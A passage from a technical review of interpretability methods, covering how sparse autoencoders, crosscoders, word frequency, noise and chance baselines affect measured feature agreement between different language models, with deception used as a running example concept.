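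The calculation assumes that every feature has the same chance of being found, but in the nine runs on Pythia, some features reappeared almost every time and others almost never. If each feature had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1.3% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight other dictionaries, but about 35% were.

This makes the 83% much less informative about the features as a whole. If 30 of 100 features always reappear, 70 never do, and all 25 matches between the models are among the 30, then 83% of the reliably found features are shared. The other 70 could all be shared or all be exclusive to one model, so the true share could be anywhere from 25% to 95%.

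The ceiling and the match rate also have to use the same measure. The 30% figure uses cosine similarity between directions, which has no meaning across two unaligned models, so it can't be the ceiling for a match rate based on correlated activity. Wang and colleagues used activity correlation for both comparisons. The average correlation between Pythia and Mamba was 84% of the average between two sets of dictionaries for one Pythia model, or 91% in another version of the paper (0.74 out of 0.81). These percentages don't measure how many features the models share, but they suggest that much of the apparent difference between the models came from the dictionaries.

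Word features and abstract features may need separate ceilings, each set by how well two dictionaries trained on the same model match. Suppose two such dictionaries share 60% of word features but only 20% of abstract ones, while dictionaries from two different models share 45% and 15%. The match between models is three times higher for word features, but both figures are 75% of their ceilings. Wang and colleagues come closest to testing this. They found that complex features match less well between different models, and that this tendency was weaker between two dictionaries for the same model, so dictionary noise probably doesn't fully explain it.

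No single number will serve as the ceiling for every study, because it depends heavily on how the dictionaries were trained:

- Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached an average similarity of 0.80 between runs of TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. This is an average over pairs, so it can't be compared directly with the 30% of features that passed a threshold.
- Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights, and the features shared by three runs rose from under 2% of live features to about 35%. However, the penalty killed most of the dictionary. In one setting it left 1,699 live features out of 16,384, so the number of shared features rose only from at most about 330 to about 600.
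- In the comparison of SAE types by Gerasimov and colleagues, a penalised SAE had 81% stable features but explained 83% of the variance in the hidden states, while a TopK SAE had 52% and explained 89%.

Shared starting weights can also inflate the ceiling. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, that every dictionary in it started from the same seed, which may partly explain why any two of them agree. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that researchers report stability across seeds and treat a dictionary as one of several valid decompositions. A comparison between models therefore requires at least two dictionaries per model, trained with different seeds but the same settings.

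### Splitting and absorption

Even when both models represent a concept, their dictionaries may divide it differently. In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a general one. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with one feature for commas and another for question marks but none for punctuation. Larger dictionaries split features more. A general deception feature in one dictionary might therefore correlate only moderately with each of the other dictionary's separate features for forgery, bluffing and false alibis.

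In feature absorption, the dictionary has a feature for a general concept, but that feature fails to activate on some examples of the concept. A feature for words that start with L may not activate on "lion", because a feature for "lion" already includes that information. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains why training favours this. Suppose a general concept has direction w₁ and a specific one has direction w₂. The directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the specific concept never occurs without the general one. When both are present, the hidden state is w₁ + w₂. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs two active features, with a total activity of 2. A dictionary that stores the combined direction (w₁ + w₂)/√2 needs only one, with an activity of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the hidden state perfectly, but the second has a smaller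 sparsity penalty, and its general feature does not activate.

Absorption can make two models look different even if they represent a concept identically. Suppose both have a feature for lying that should activate on the same 100 tokens. If the feature fails to activate on 30 tokens about forgery in one dictionary and on 30 different tokens about bluffing in the other, each feature is active on 70 tokens, but both are active on only 40. Their correlation drops from 1 to about 0.57. In one set of dictionaries that the survey describes, average absorption rates reached about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Still, Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption is probably not the main cause of seed instability, because absorption gets worse with longer training while agreement between seeds improves.

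A dictionary can also merge specific concepts into general ones. *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) considers a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as its members. If k members are present at once, giving each its own feature incurs the penalty k times. A single family feature incurs it once but adds some error, which depends on how far each member differs from the family direction. If that difference has size α, the single feature gives a lower total of penalty and error once the penalty exceeds α²k/(k − 1). A researcher who chooses a strong penalty for one model and a weak one for the other could therefore get mostly general features from the first and specific ones from the second.

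A dictionary has room for a limited number of features, so it may represent common and rare concepts differently. Training is more likely to produce a feature for a common special case because that feature reduces the penalty on many tokens. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts three stages as a dictionary grows. Small dictionaries learn one general feature for a whole family of concepts, medium ones replace it with features that each combine the family with one member, and large ones learn separate features for the family and its members. If common families reach the middle stage at smaller dictionary sizes than rare ones, a dictionary could lack a general feature for a common concept but still have one for a rare concept.

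Little direct evidence supports this. *C²R* (2026) measured absorption for 26 features, one per letter of the alphabet. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, and absorption rose slightly with letter frequency (rank correlation 0.40, p = 0.041). The ordinary correlation was 0.30 and not statistically significant. The experiment also tested a training method meant to reduce absorption, so dictionaries trained without it may behave differently.

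A bigger problem is that rare concepts may never get a feature at all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features with realistically uneven frequencies. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the features each SAE recovered were among the most frequent. A rare abstract concept could therefore be present in both models but missing from both dictionaries, and no matching method would find it.

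### Features in models that have learned nothing

A dictionary can also contain plausible features that the model never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). A language model explained 100 features from each dictionary, then used each explanation to judge which highlighted tokens had activated the feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well on this test as features from the trained models.

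A random network still turns the word "lion" into a consistent pattern of numbers, which a dictionary can pick out. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, and the scores fell to near chance.

They then measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, features at every layer responded to only one or a few tokens. This measure is more useful for our question than the explanation scores, though it can't distinguish a feature that represents a concept from one that responds to a long list of words.

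Dictionaries can score well for interpretability without learning much. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding the features' directions or activation patterns at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. The researchers had noticed that directions in ordinary SAEs tend to stay near their random starting points, which could help explain why different seeds give different features.

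A pair of matched features with clear explanations is weak evidence that two models learned the same thing, because two untrained models could both yield "lion" detectors that are active on the same tokens. Repeating the comparison with two randomised models would show how much agreement comes from the text alone. Lan and colleagues ran a control that doesn't quite do this, since it compared a trained model with a randomised one. Another check is whether features are stable across seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a random GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, although many features still had high explanation scores.

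### Training one dictionary on two models

A crosscoder avoids pairing altogether by training one dictionary on both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe a version that works as follows. Both models read the same text, and the program lines up their tokens. Each model has its own encoder, which proposes an activity for every feature. The crosscoder averages the two proposals and keeps only the largest values, which gives each feature i a single activity fᵢ for both models. Each feature also has two decoder directions, dᵢᴬ for model A and dᵢᴮ for model B, and these reconstruct the two hidden states:

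x̂ᴬ = Σᵢ fᵢ·dᵢᴬ  and  x̂ᴮ = Σᵢ fᵢ·dᵢᴮ

Training reduces the sum of the two reconstruction errors. Afterwards, the lengths of the two directions show how much the feature contributes to each model:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A ratio near 0.5 labels the feature as shared, near 1 as exclusive to A, and near 0 as exclusive to B. The ratio doesn't measure what the feature represents. Because both models use the same activity fᵢ, a shared feature is active on the same tokens in both by construction. This agreement is therefore an assumption of the method, whereas it would be a finding if each model had its own dictionary.

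The training objective also favours shared features. Each feature takes up one place in the dictionary, but a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models, while an exclusive feature reduces it for only one. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that crosscoders consistently learned the exclusive concepts later. In a comparison of two real models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average ratio of 0.89, so they still contributed to Qwen.

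Their remedy, the dedicated-feature crosscoder, divides the dictionary into three parts before training. One part can reconstruct only model A, another only model B, and the third both. On the artificial data it found more of the exclusive concepts, particularly when the dictionary was small, but it also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive. On the real models it found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. These features affect what the models say about political topics, so at least some differences between models go well beyond vocabulary. The method can't measure what proportion of features are shared, because the researchers set the size of each part themselves and reserved 5% for exclusive features.

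The part of a crosscoder's dictionary reserved for shared features can still hold information that only one model learned. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) trained 48 crosscoders on a base model and a version of it trained to call software tools. The base model never chose the correct tool on its own, but it chose correctly 6.8% of the time on average when they replaced its hidden states with the crosscoder's reconstructions. Information about tool use had leaked from the trained model through the joint dictionary. A safety-relevant feature labelled as shared could likewise come mostly from one model.

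The opposite mistake is to split a shared concept into two features, each exclusive to one model. Some crosscoders allow this because they penalise each feature's activity multiplied by the combined length of its two directions. The penalty is then the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive ones that do the same job. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes this problem and finds that limiting the number of active features discourages it, because two features use up more of the limit than one.

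#### Firing rates in a mixture-of-experts comparison

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two small models trained from scratch on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. One was a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. The best crosscoder classified 18,940 features (about 82%) as shared, 3,226 as exclusive to the dense model and 910 as exclusive to the mixture of experts.

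That percentage depends on a broad definition of "exclusive". The definition uses a rescaled length ratio with cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7, so a feature counts as exclusive if its direction in one model is less than 60% as long as in the other. An "exclusive" feature may therefore contribute quite a lot to both models. The crosscoder also had a set of features that were forced to be shared.

Features exclusive to the mixture of experts were active more often than shared features, while those exclusive to the dense model were active less often. In earlier comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, both exclusive groups were active more often than the shared group. We therefore can't assume that shared features are active more often than exclusive ones. Chaudhari and colleagues did not examine what the features represent, so these activation rates don't show whether either group is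 more abstract.

They also argue that an ordinary crosscoder overestimates what the models share, because many supposedly shared features had decoder directions with a cosine similarity near zero, and some pointed in opposite directions. This would be good evidence if the comparison were between a model and its fine-tuned version, which start with the same internal coordinates, but it is much weaker for two models trained separately, because their directions can't be compared this way. The artificial data and the leak of tool use are better reasons to distrust the "shared" label.

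### Shared concepts in vision models

Some of the clearest examples of shared features above the level of surface patterns come from vision models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained one dictionary of 6,144 concepts on three of them: DinoV2, which learned from images alone, SigLIP, which learned from images with captions, and ViT, which learned from labelled images. Each training step encoded the hidden states of one randomly chosen model and used the result to reconstruct those of all three. Unlike a crosscoder, the trained dictionary can compute a concept's activity in each model separately, so the researchers could test whether a concept was active in all three models on the same part of an image.

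The shared concepts ranged from yellow, blue and curves to dog faces, the open jaws of animals and the faces of animals in a group. The last is hard to reduce to a colour or texture. But the examples came from the 100 concepts that contributed most to the reconstructions, and object parts are still visible, unlike an intention to deceive. When a concept was active in one model, it was active in all three only 27% to 34% of the time on average, depending on the model, though the figure was 50% to 80% for roughly the top 100 concepts.

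Thasarathan and colleagues report that the most important concepts are also the most universal. The correlation between a concept's importance and the number of times it was active in all three models at once was 0.63, rising to 0.89 among concepts that were active together at least 1,000 times. Frequency probably explains part of this. They calculated importance from a concept's average activity over all images, so a common concept tends to score higher on both measures even if the models agree about it no better than about a rare one.

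They also compared the universal dictionary with an ordinary one for each model. Only 23% to 38% of the concepts had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, which they took as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But two ordinary dictionaries trained on the same model with different random seeds might have overlapped just as little, and they didn't train a second ordinary dictionary for each model to check.

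## How word frequency raises and lowers measured agreement

The correlation between two features depends on which tokens they are active on, and therefore on how often those tokens occur in the text. Two different features can look alike because both are active on the same common word, and two matching features can look unrelated because they are rarely active. Both are frequency confounds, meaning distortions of measured agreement caused by how often words or features occur. The first raises scores and the second lowers them, so no single adjustment removes both.

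### How a common word inflates a correlation

Suppose a feature in model A and a feature in model B are each active on 30 tokens of a 30,000-token sample. Both respond to the word "lied", which occurs 27 times. A's feature is also active on three tokens about forged documents, and B's on three tokens about card games. For rarely active features that are simply on or off, the correlation is close to k/√(mn), where k is the number of tokens they share and m and n are their totals:

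r ≈ 27/√(30 × 30) = 0.90

The two features have nothing in common beyond the word, although they look like an excellent match. Only the other three tokens for each feature could show what else it represents, and those tokens are completely different.

The correlation between two features depends on how often their shared word occurs in the text. If the word occurs w times and each feature is also active on u other tokens, with no overlap between the two sets, the correlation is about w/(w + u). With u = 3, it is 0.90 when the word occurs 27 times, 0.50 when it occurs three times and 0.25 when it occurs once, even though the features are the same in all three cases. Graded activity can inflate the correlation further. If both features are three times as active on the shared word "lied" as on their other tokens, the correlation rises from 0.90 to about 0.99. The filter that Lan and colleagues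 used would keep this pair, because it only removes pairs without a top token in common.

Hidden states also strongly reflect the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) studied nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters and found that activity overlapped more when the same word was used with two different meanings than when two different words had the same meaning.

### How much of a dictionary single words explain

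Features like the one in the "lied" example seem to be common. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated in *Tokenized SAEs* that 35% to 45% of the features in a public dictionary for GPT-2 small reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. They gave the model one token at a time, preceded only by the marker that opens a text, and recorded which features became active. In layer 8, 76% of the features responded to at least one token on its own. A minority responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features seemed to have more interesting meanings.

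Dooms and Wilhelm attribute this to the dictionaries' training text, in which many short sequences occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary one. Hidden states also depend heavily on the last few tokens. In GPT-2 small, the last three were generally enough to approximate the hidden state that the whole text produces. A dictionary can therefore reduce its error most by devoting features to common words and phrases.

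These percentages probably overstate how many features are purely lexical, because a real feature for lying should also respond to the word "lying" on its own. The estimate also depends heavily on how a lexical feature is defined. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used a much stricter definition. One complete word had to account for at least 60% of a feature's 20 strongest activations, and the second-strongest activation had to be at least 30% weaker than the strongest. Only 364 of the 294,912 features across GPT-2 small's 12 layers qualified, and 91% of those were in the first layer. Including word fragments raised the count to 4,227.

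Cho and colleagues also found that about two thirds of single-word features responded to tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, so most were not for the most frequent words. That range includes many ordinary nouns and verbs. For 24% of the single-word features in GPT-2, a Gemma model had a feature with a similar written explanation. The comparison used only the explanations, so it doesn't show that the features are active on the same tokens.

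### A shared direction for word frequency

Frequency can also inflate scores that don't involve dictionaries. To calculate how likely each token is to come next, a language model compares its final hidden state with a vector for that token, called an output embedding. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) identified a direction in the output embeddings of GPT-2 and BERT that tracks how common each word is. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that the embeddings encode the logarithm of a token's average probability along a common direction, and that models learn token frequencies very early in training. Open models from many developers have similar directions, as expected, since predicting common words is an easy way to improve accuracy.

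Such a direction is a shared feature under any definition of universality, but it says nothing about what a word means. It can still raise a representational similarity score. Suppose the distance between two words in each model is the sum of a part F that depends on their difference in frequency and an unrelated remainder R, which is independent between the models. If F accounts for the same share of the variance in both, the correlation between the two lists of distances is

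r = Var(F) / (Var(F) + Var(R))

If frequency accounts for 30% of the variance, two models that represent meaning in completely different ways will still have a measured agreement of 0.30. This is probably a bigger risk when comparing embeddings than when comparing hidden states. In BERT-base, hidden states just before the final prediction step were nearly perpendicular to the frequency direction, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08.

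### How noise hides agreement about rare concepts

A model sees a rare concept in fewer examples, so it learns the concept less precisely, and a dictionary trained on the model adds errors of its own. Write the measured activity of the two features as a = s_A + e_A and b = s_B + e_B, where s is the part that tracks the concept and e is random error. A feature's reliability R is the share of its variance that comes from s. If the errors are independent of each other and of the concept, they add nothing to the covariance but do increase both variances, so

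r_observed = Cov(s_A, s_B) / √(Var(a) · Var(b)) = r_true · √(R_A · R_B)

If a pair of common features has a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If a pair of rare features has the same true correlation but reliabilities of 0.3, the observed correlation is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. A researcher would probably accept the common pair and discard the rare one, even though the underlying match is equally good.

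In principle, dividing the measured correlation by √(R_A · R_B) corrects for unreliability, and researchers can estimate the reliabilities by training each dictionary or model twice. In practice, when reliability is low, a small error in these estimates can change the result a lot. If the measured correlation is 0.24 and both reliabilities are 0.3, the corrected correlation is 0.8. If the researcher mistakenly estimates the reliabilities at 0.2, it is 1.2, which is impossible. The errors in the two models may also not be independent. Two models that learned a rare word from the same few web pages could make the same mistakes about it, which would raise their measured agreement.

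Small samples add a separate problem. A feature that is active once per 100,000 tokens is expected to appear 0.3 times in 30,000 tokens, the size of the larger samples that Lan and colleagues used. If activations were independent of one another, the chances would be as follows:

| How often the feature is active | Expected activations in 30,000 tokens | Chance of none | Tokens needed to expect 30 activations |
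|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 1,000 tokens | 30 | almost 0% | 30,000 |
| Once per 10,000 tokens | 3 | 5% | 300,000 |
| Once per 100,000 tokens | 0.3 | 74% | 3 million |
| Once per million tokens | 0.03 | 97% | 30 million |

Real text is less favourable than this, because a rare concept tends to appear many times in a few documents and nowhere else, and a sample can easily miss all of those documents.

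A small sample can also create false matches. Suppose A's rare feature is active on only one token in the sample. Dozens of B's features may be active on that token too, and if one of them is active nowhere else in the sample, its correlation with A's feature is 1. A rare feature can therefore have a meaningless perfect match or no match.

### Agreement between models for common and rare words

Bangachev and colleagues measured how agreement changes with word frequency, starting from a statistical model of what a hidden state contains:

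f(X) = A · (Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + η(X)

Here f(X) is a model's vector for input X, and Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros showing which attributes the input has, such as "animal" and "small" for a mouse. This signal is the same for every model. M(X) lists how strongly a particular model expresses each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A contains that model's direction for each attribute. M and A vary with architecture and training, so they are the source of bias. η(X) is noise from learning with limited data.

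The similarity of two inputs then has three parts. The signal grows with the number of attributes they share. The bias comes from overlap between the directions of different attributes, so it is small when those directions are nearly perpendicular. The noise is at most three times the largest error in either vector. If bias and noise are small, inputs that share many attributes will be close neighbours in every model. But a large enough error can move a rare word away from the neighbours it would otherwise have.

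The error of an average normally shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Bangachev and colleagues therefore expected the error for a word of frequency f to be proportional to 1/√f, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the error. To test this, they listed common English words by frequency and moved a window of 500 words down the list, 250 words at a time. Within each window, they measured the overlap between a word's ten nearest neighbours in one model and its ten nearest in another. Two random lists of ten would share about 2% of their words in every window, so chance doesn't produce a trend.

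The main experiment compared six language models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, to six text-embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for tasks such as search. For the language models, the researchers averaged a word's hidden states at the middle layer. Agreement fell as words became rarer, and the decline was approximately linear in 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. Most other similarity scores showed the same trend, but a version of SVCCA limited to ten dimensions did not.

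The trend was somewhat weaker between two language models, but still strong for the neighbour score. The researchers left out pairs from the same family because similar training data would give both models similar errors. Within a family, larger models typically had a stronger trend. Bangachev and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have less bias, so noise affects the result more.

They also ran two controls. Rare words are more likely to consist of several tokens, so in one control they kept only words that were a single token in every model. Words like "the" and "of" are common, so in the other they kept only nouns, only verbs or only adjectives. The trend persisted in both, though they published plots only of the neighbour score for nouns. The single-token control covers a narrower range of frequencies because it removes many of the rarest words.

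These experiments are good evidence that agreement declines as words get rarer, but weaker evidence that noise is the cause. Under Zipf's law, 1/√f is proportional to the square root of a word's rank, so many smooth declines along the list would fit a straight line fairly well when plotted against 1/√f. Adjacent windows also share half their words, so their scores are not independent. Rarer words may also have fewer close relatives among their possible neighbours, which all come from the same window. For example, "cat" and "dog" may fall in the same window while "ferret" and "stoat" fall in different ones. A word without close relatives in its window would have an almost arbitrary list of neighbours, even if both models had learned it perfectly.

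#### Sparse features and centring

Bangachev and colleagues tested the signal and bias parts of their account on images and their captions, using 30 sets of vectors from language, text-embedding, image and multimodal models. They trained an SAE on each set and repeated the neighbour comparison using feature activities. Agreement was usually higher than with the original vectors, especially between image models and text models. The gain between language models was small because their agreement was already very high. With 100 neighbours instead of ten, the SAE features consistently lowered agreement, which fits their claim that models share close neighbourhoods more than overall geometry. The attributes in a caption may be as concrete as "dog" or "beach", so higher agreement does not by itself show that models share abstract concepts.

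To reduce bias, each model's vectors were centred by subtracting their average, then rescaled to length 1. Centring raised agreement for nearly every pair of models and every score. It does not control for word frequency, because subtracting the same vector from every word leaves the difference between a common word and a rare one unchanged. It also does not make scores comparable between models of different widths, which requires a separate calibration.

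### A frequency threshold for linear relations

Most tools for comparing models look for directions or linear maps, but a model may not represent a rare fact linearly. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied about two dozen factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a linear map from the hidden state of the subject to that of the answer:

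o ≈ W·s + b

They then used the map to edit the subject's hidden state. For example, they would try to change the hidden state for Miles Davis so that the model named the guitar as his instrument instead of the trumpet. They call the proportion of edits that worked "causality" and use it to measure how well a single linear map captures the relation.

Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the training data. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the typical pair had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. These thresholds held at every stage of training the researchers tested, so the number of examples mattered more than how far training had progressed.

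Two models can therefore encode the same fact without sharing a linear representation of it. A relation whose pairs appear together 2,000 times in the training data would probably be linear in OLMo-7B but not in OLMo-1B. When given worked examples, OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, but its linear representation of that relation scored only 44% on causality. The star and constellation pairs had appeared together about 21 times on average in its training data. A method that looks for a shared direction could miss such facts, and comparing the models on more text wouldn't help.

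The link between frequency and linearity also carries over from one model to another. Merullo and colleagues trained a program to use the quality of OLMo's linear maps to estimate how often an answer occurs in OLMo's training data, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. But the study tested only factual relations, mostly about named subjects, so the thresholds may not apply to concepts like deception, which have no fixed list of subjects and answers.

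### Are rare concepts shared?

Lower agreement on rare words could mean that models share rare concepts but learn them noisily, or that they represent those concepts differently. If noise is the cause, better data and larger samples should reveal matches that current studies miss. If the models really differ, a monitor for a rare concept may not transfer between them, however carefully researchers fit it.

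Several results suggest that noise makes rare features match less well. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reports that the input embeddings of frequent tokens settle first because training updates them most often. Song and colleagues found that agreement between dictionaries for the same model depends on how frequent the features are. Differences between models can't explain that result, so rarity alone can lower agreement.

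Some missing matches may also reflect only a different choice of axes, as with the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues studied. To check whether these features matter less only because they are active less often, the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Switching off the unstable features still had a much smaller effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions. Since many of them respond to spelling patterns, the result gives little information about rare abstract concepts.

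*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also examined how single models process common and rare tokens. The study divided the Pythia vocabulary into four frequency bands and gave five models the same copying task with tokens from each band. It extracted 75 circuits, including some from a control that sampled tokens by their natural frequency. The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one band also helped the models copy tokens from the others, and a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuit's performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The apparent specialisation came mostly from the extraction method. However, copying a token doesn't require knowing what it means, and the study didn't compare features inside components.

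In other studies, common words don't always match better across models. A 2022 comparison by Lenci and colleagues, cited in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025), found that models agreed less about very frequent words than about words of medium or low frequency. Ognev and colleagues found almost the same number of shared active features for common and rare tokens. Bangachev and colleagues tested words alone, but Ognev and colleagues used running text, where the context may supply meaning that a rare word lacks by itself.

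Noise probably explains some of the decline in agreement for rare words, but we can't tell how much. None of these studies ran a more decisive test, which would train the same model more than once to measure each word's reliability, then use those measurements to correct the agreement between different models. If the corrected scores were no longer lower for rare words, noise would be enough to explain the decline.

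A concept can be common even when a particular word for it is rare. Few texts use "prevaricate", but models can learn about lying from "lie", "mislead", "pretend" and many stories that use none of these words. Models could represent "prevaricate" differently while sharing a feature for lying.

### Concreteness as a second confound

Abstract and concrete words differ in ways that frequency doesn't capture. Iaia and colleagues asked 40 German speakers which of three nouns was the odd one out, covering all 9,880 possible triplets of 40 nouns. They used the answers to estimate how similar people find each pair of words, then compared the estimates with word embeddings from five models. The rank correlation ranged from 0.14 for a German GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

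The researchers chose nouns that let them separate concreteness from frequency. Eight concrete and eight abstract nouns were similar in frequency, length and spelling, while eight frequent and eight infrequent nouns were similar in concreteness. The remaining eight were typical of the group. The researchers used regression to remove one property at a time from the models' embeddings. Removing concreteness reduced agreement with people by 20.6% on average, and the reduction was significant in all five models. Removing frequency had a significant effect only on BERT large, and that effect was below 7.6%.

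For this set of words, humans and models agree partly because both separate concrete nouns from abstract ones, and frequency contributes little. The result may not extend to agreement between models. The experiment also used only 40 nouns with a limited range of frequencies, so it was less likely to detect a frequency effect. Still, the result suggests that a study comparing "deception" with "hammer" should control for concreteness as well as frequency. Otherwise, a high agreement score could mean only that both models separate abstract nouns from concrete ones.

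### Controls for frequency

One remedy is to compare only features that are active about equally often. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) does this for two groups of features within the same dictionary. It ranks features by how often they are active, then pairs each feature in one group with the closest unpaired feature in the other, up to a maximum difference in rank. With a limit of 5 percentile points, it kept 55% of the possible pairs and reduced the standardised difference in frequency between the groups from 0.72 to 0.03. With a limit of 20 points, it kept 86% but left a difference of 0.17. The gap in accuracy between the groups remained under every limit, so frequency alone didn't explain it. Matching on frequency doesn't remove other differences, including those in syntax, position and meaning.

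Frequency matching can also change a conclusion. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a new type of dictionary with a standard one and found features that seemed to exist only in the new type. These features were typically active on 0.8% to 1.0% of tokens, while shared features were active on at least 2.5%. Comparison with a baseline matched for activity rate showed that this difference in frequency explained a substantial part of the apparent novelty. The same method could test whether abstract features match less well between models than lexical ones only because they are rarer, but neither study used it for that.

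A second remedy is to build the baseline by shuffling only among words or features of similar frequency. An ordinary shuffle might pair "the" in one model with "ferret" in the other, which removes agreement in both frequency and meaning, so any real pairing that reflects frequency will score above the baseline. Shuffling within narrow frequency bands keeps most of the frequency pattern in the baseline. In the earlier example, where frequency alone produced a similarity of 0.30, an ordinary shuffle would give about 0 and a shuffle within narrow bands would give nearly 0.30.

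Two studies have used frequency bands, but neither shuffled features within bands to compare separately trained models. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) split the 1,000 most common words into ten bands and ran representational similarity analysis within each to follow how embeddings develop. Bayat Makou and colleagues used bands in their copying experiments. Bangachev and colleagues shuffled their inputs when they tested whether SAE features were correlated, but they did so without regard to frequency.

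A third option is to remove whatever activity the current token predicts. For every occurrence of a token, the researcher subtracts the feature's average activity on that token, preferably measured on separate text:

a′(t) = a(t) − average activity of the feature on the token at position t

In the "lied" example, both features are equally active on every occurrence of the word, so subtracting the word's average activation leaves zero there. The correlation then depends only on their other tokens and falls to about 0. The test is severe because a true feature for lying will often be active on "lied" too, and the subtraction removes that legitimate agreement. A correlation that survives is therefore more informative than one that disappears. Averages for rare tokens are also unreliable, and phrases such as "made it up" can still produce lexical agreement.

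Dooms and Wilhelm added a table to the dictionary with one vector for each token. Each vector supplies a first guess at the hidden state, so the features mainly need to reconstruct what the context adds. Fewer than 5% of the resulting features were active on any single token presented alone. The dictionaries reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features. In a blind rating of 20 features per dictionary, average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale for TopK SAEs, though they call these ratings preliminary. They tested the method on GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B but didn't match features between the two models.

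A simpler check is to replace one of the models with a table of token counts. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) did this when comparing language models with brain activity during scene viewing. Token counts from scene descriptions produced a pattern of agreement across brain regions much like that of the full models, and this pattern correlated at 0.78 with the one for the models' first layers. Much of the agreement may therefore have come from individual words. Because token counts ignore word order, a model that matches brain activity better than they do might still be using phrases rather than abstract concepts, so separate tests, such as scrambling the words, are necessary.

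The last remedy is to choose text in which common words don't dominate. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) shows one way to do this, although it studies how language models respond to repeated words. It started with 261 nouns, balanced between concrete and abstract, between high and low frequency (divided at about 100 occurrences per million words), and across 12 classes of meaning. Depending on the model family, 182 to 258 of the nouns were a single token, and about 168 were a single token in every family.

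A study of deception would need passages instead of single words, with as many examples of forgery or concealment as of the more common kinds of lie. Ognev and colleagues came closest by writing matched texts for 13 families of concepts, but they did not balance the concepts by frequency. Using only single-token words, as the noun list does, would also exclude many of the rare words on which agreement is most uncertain.

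## Choosing a similarity measure and a chance baseline

Like word frequency, the choice of measure, the size of the models and what a researcher counts as chance can raise a similarity score without any shared meaning. Much of the work on these problems comes from a dispute over whether AI models are converging on a common representation of the world.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, images and texts are the shadows, and a model that learns enough from either should recover the same underlying structure.

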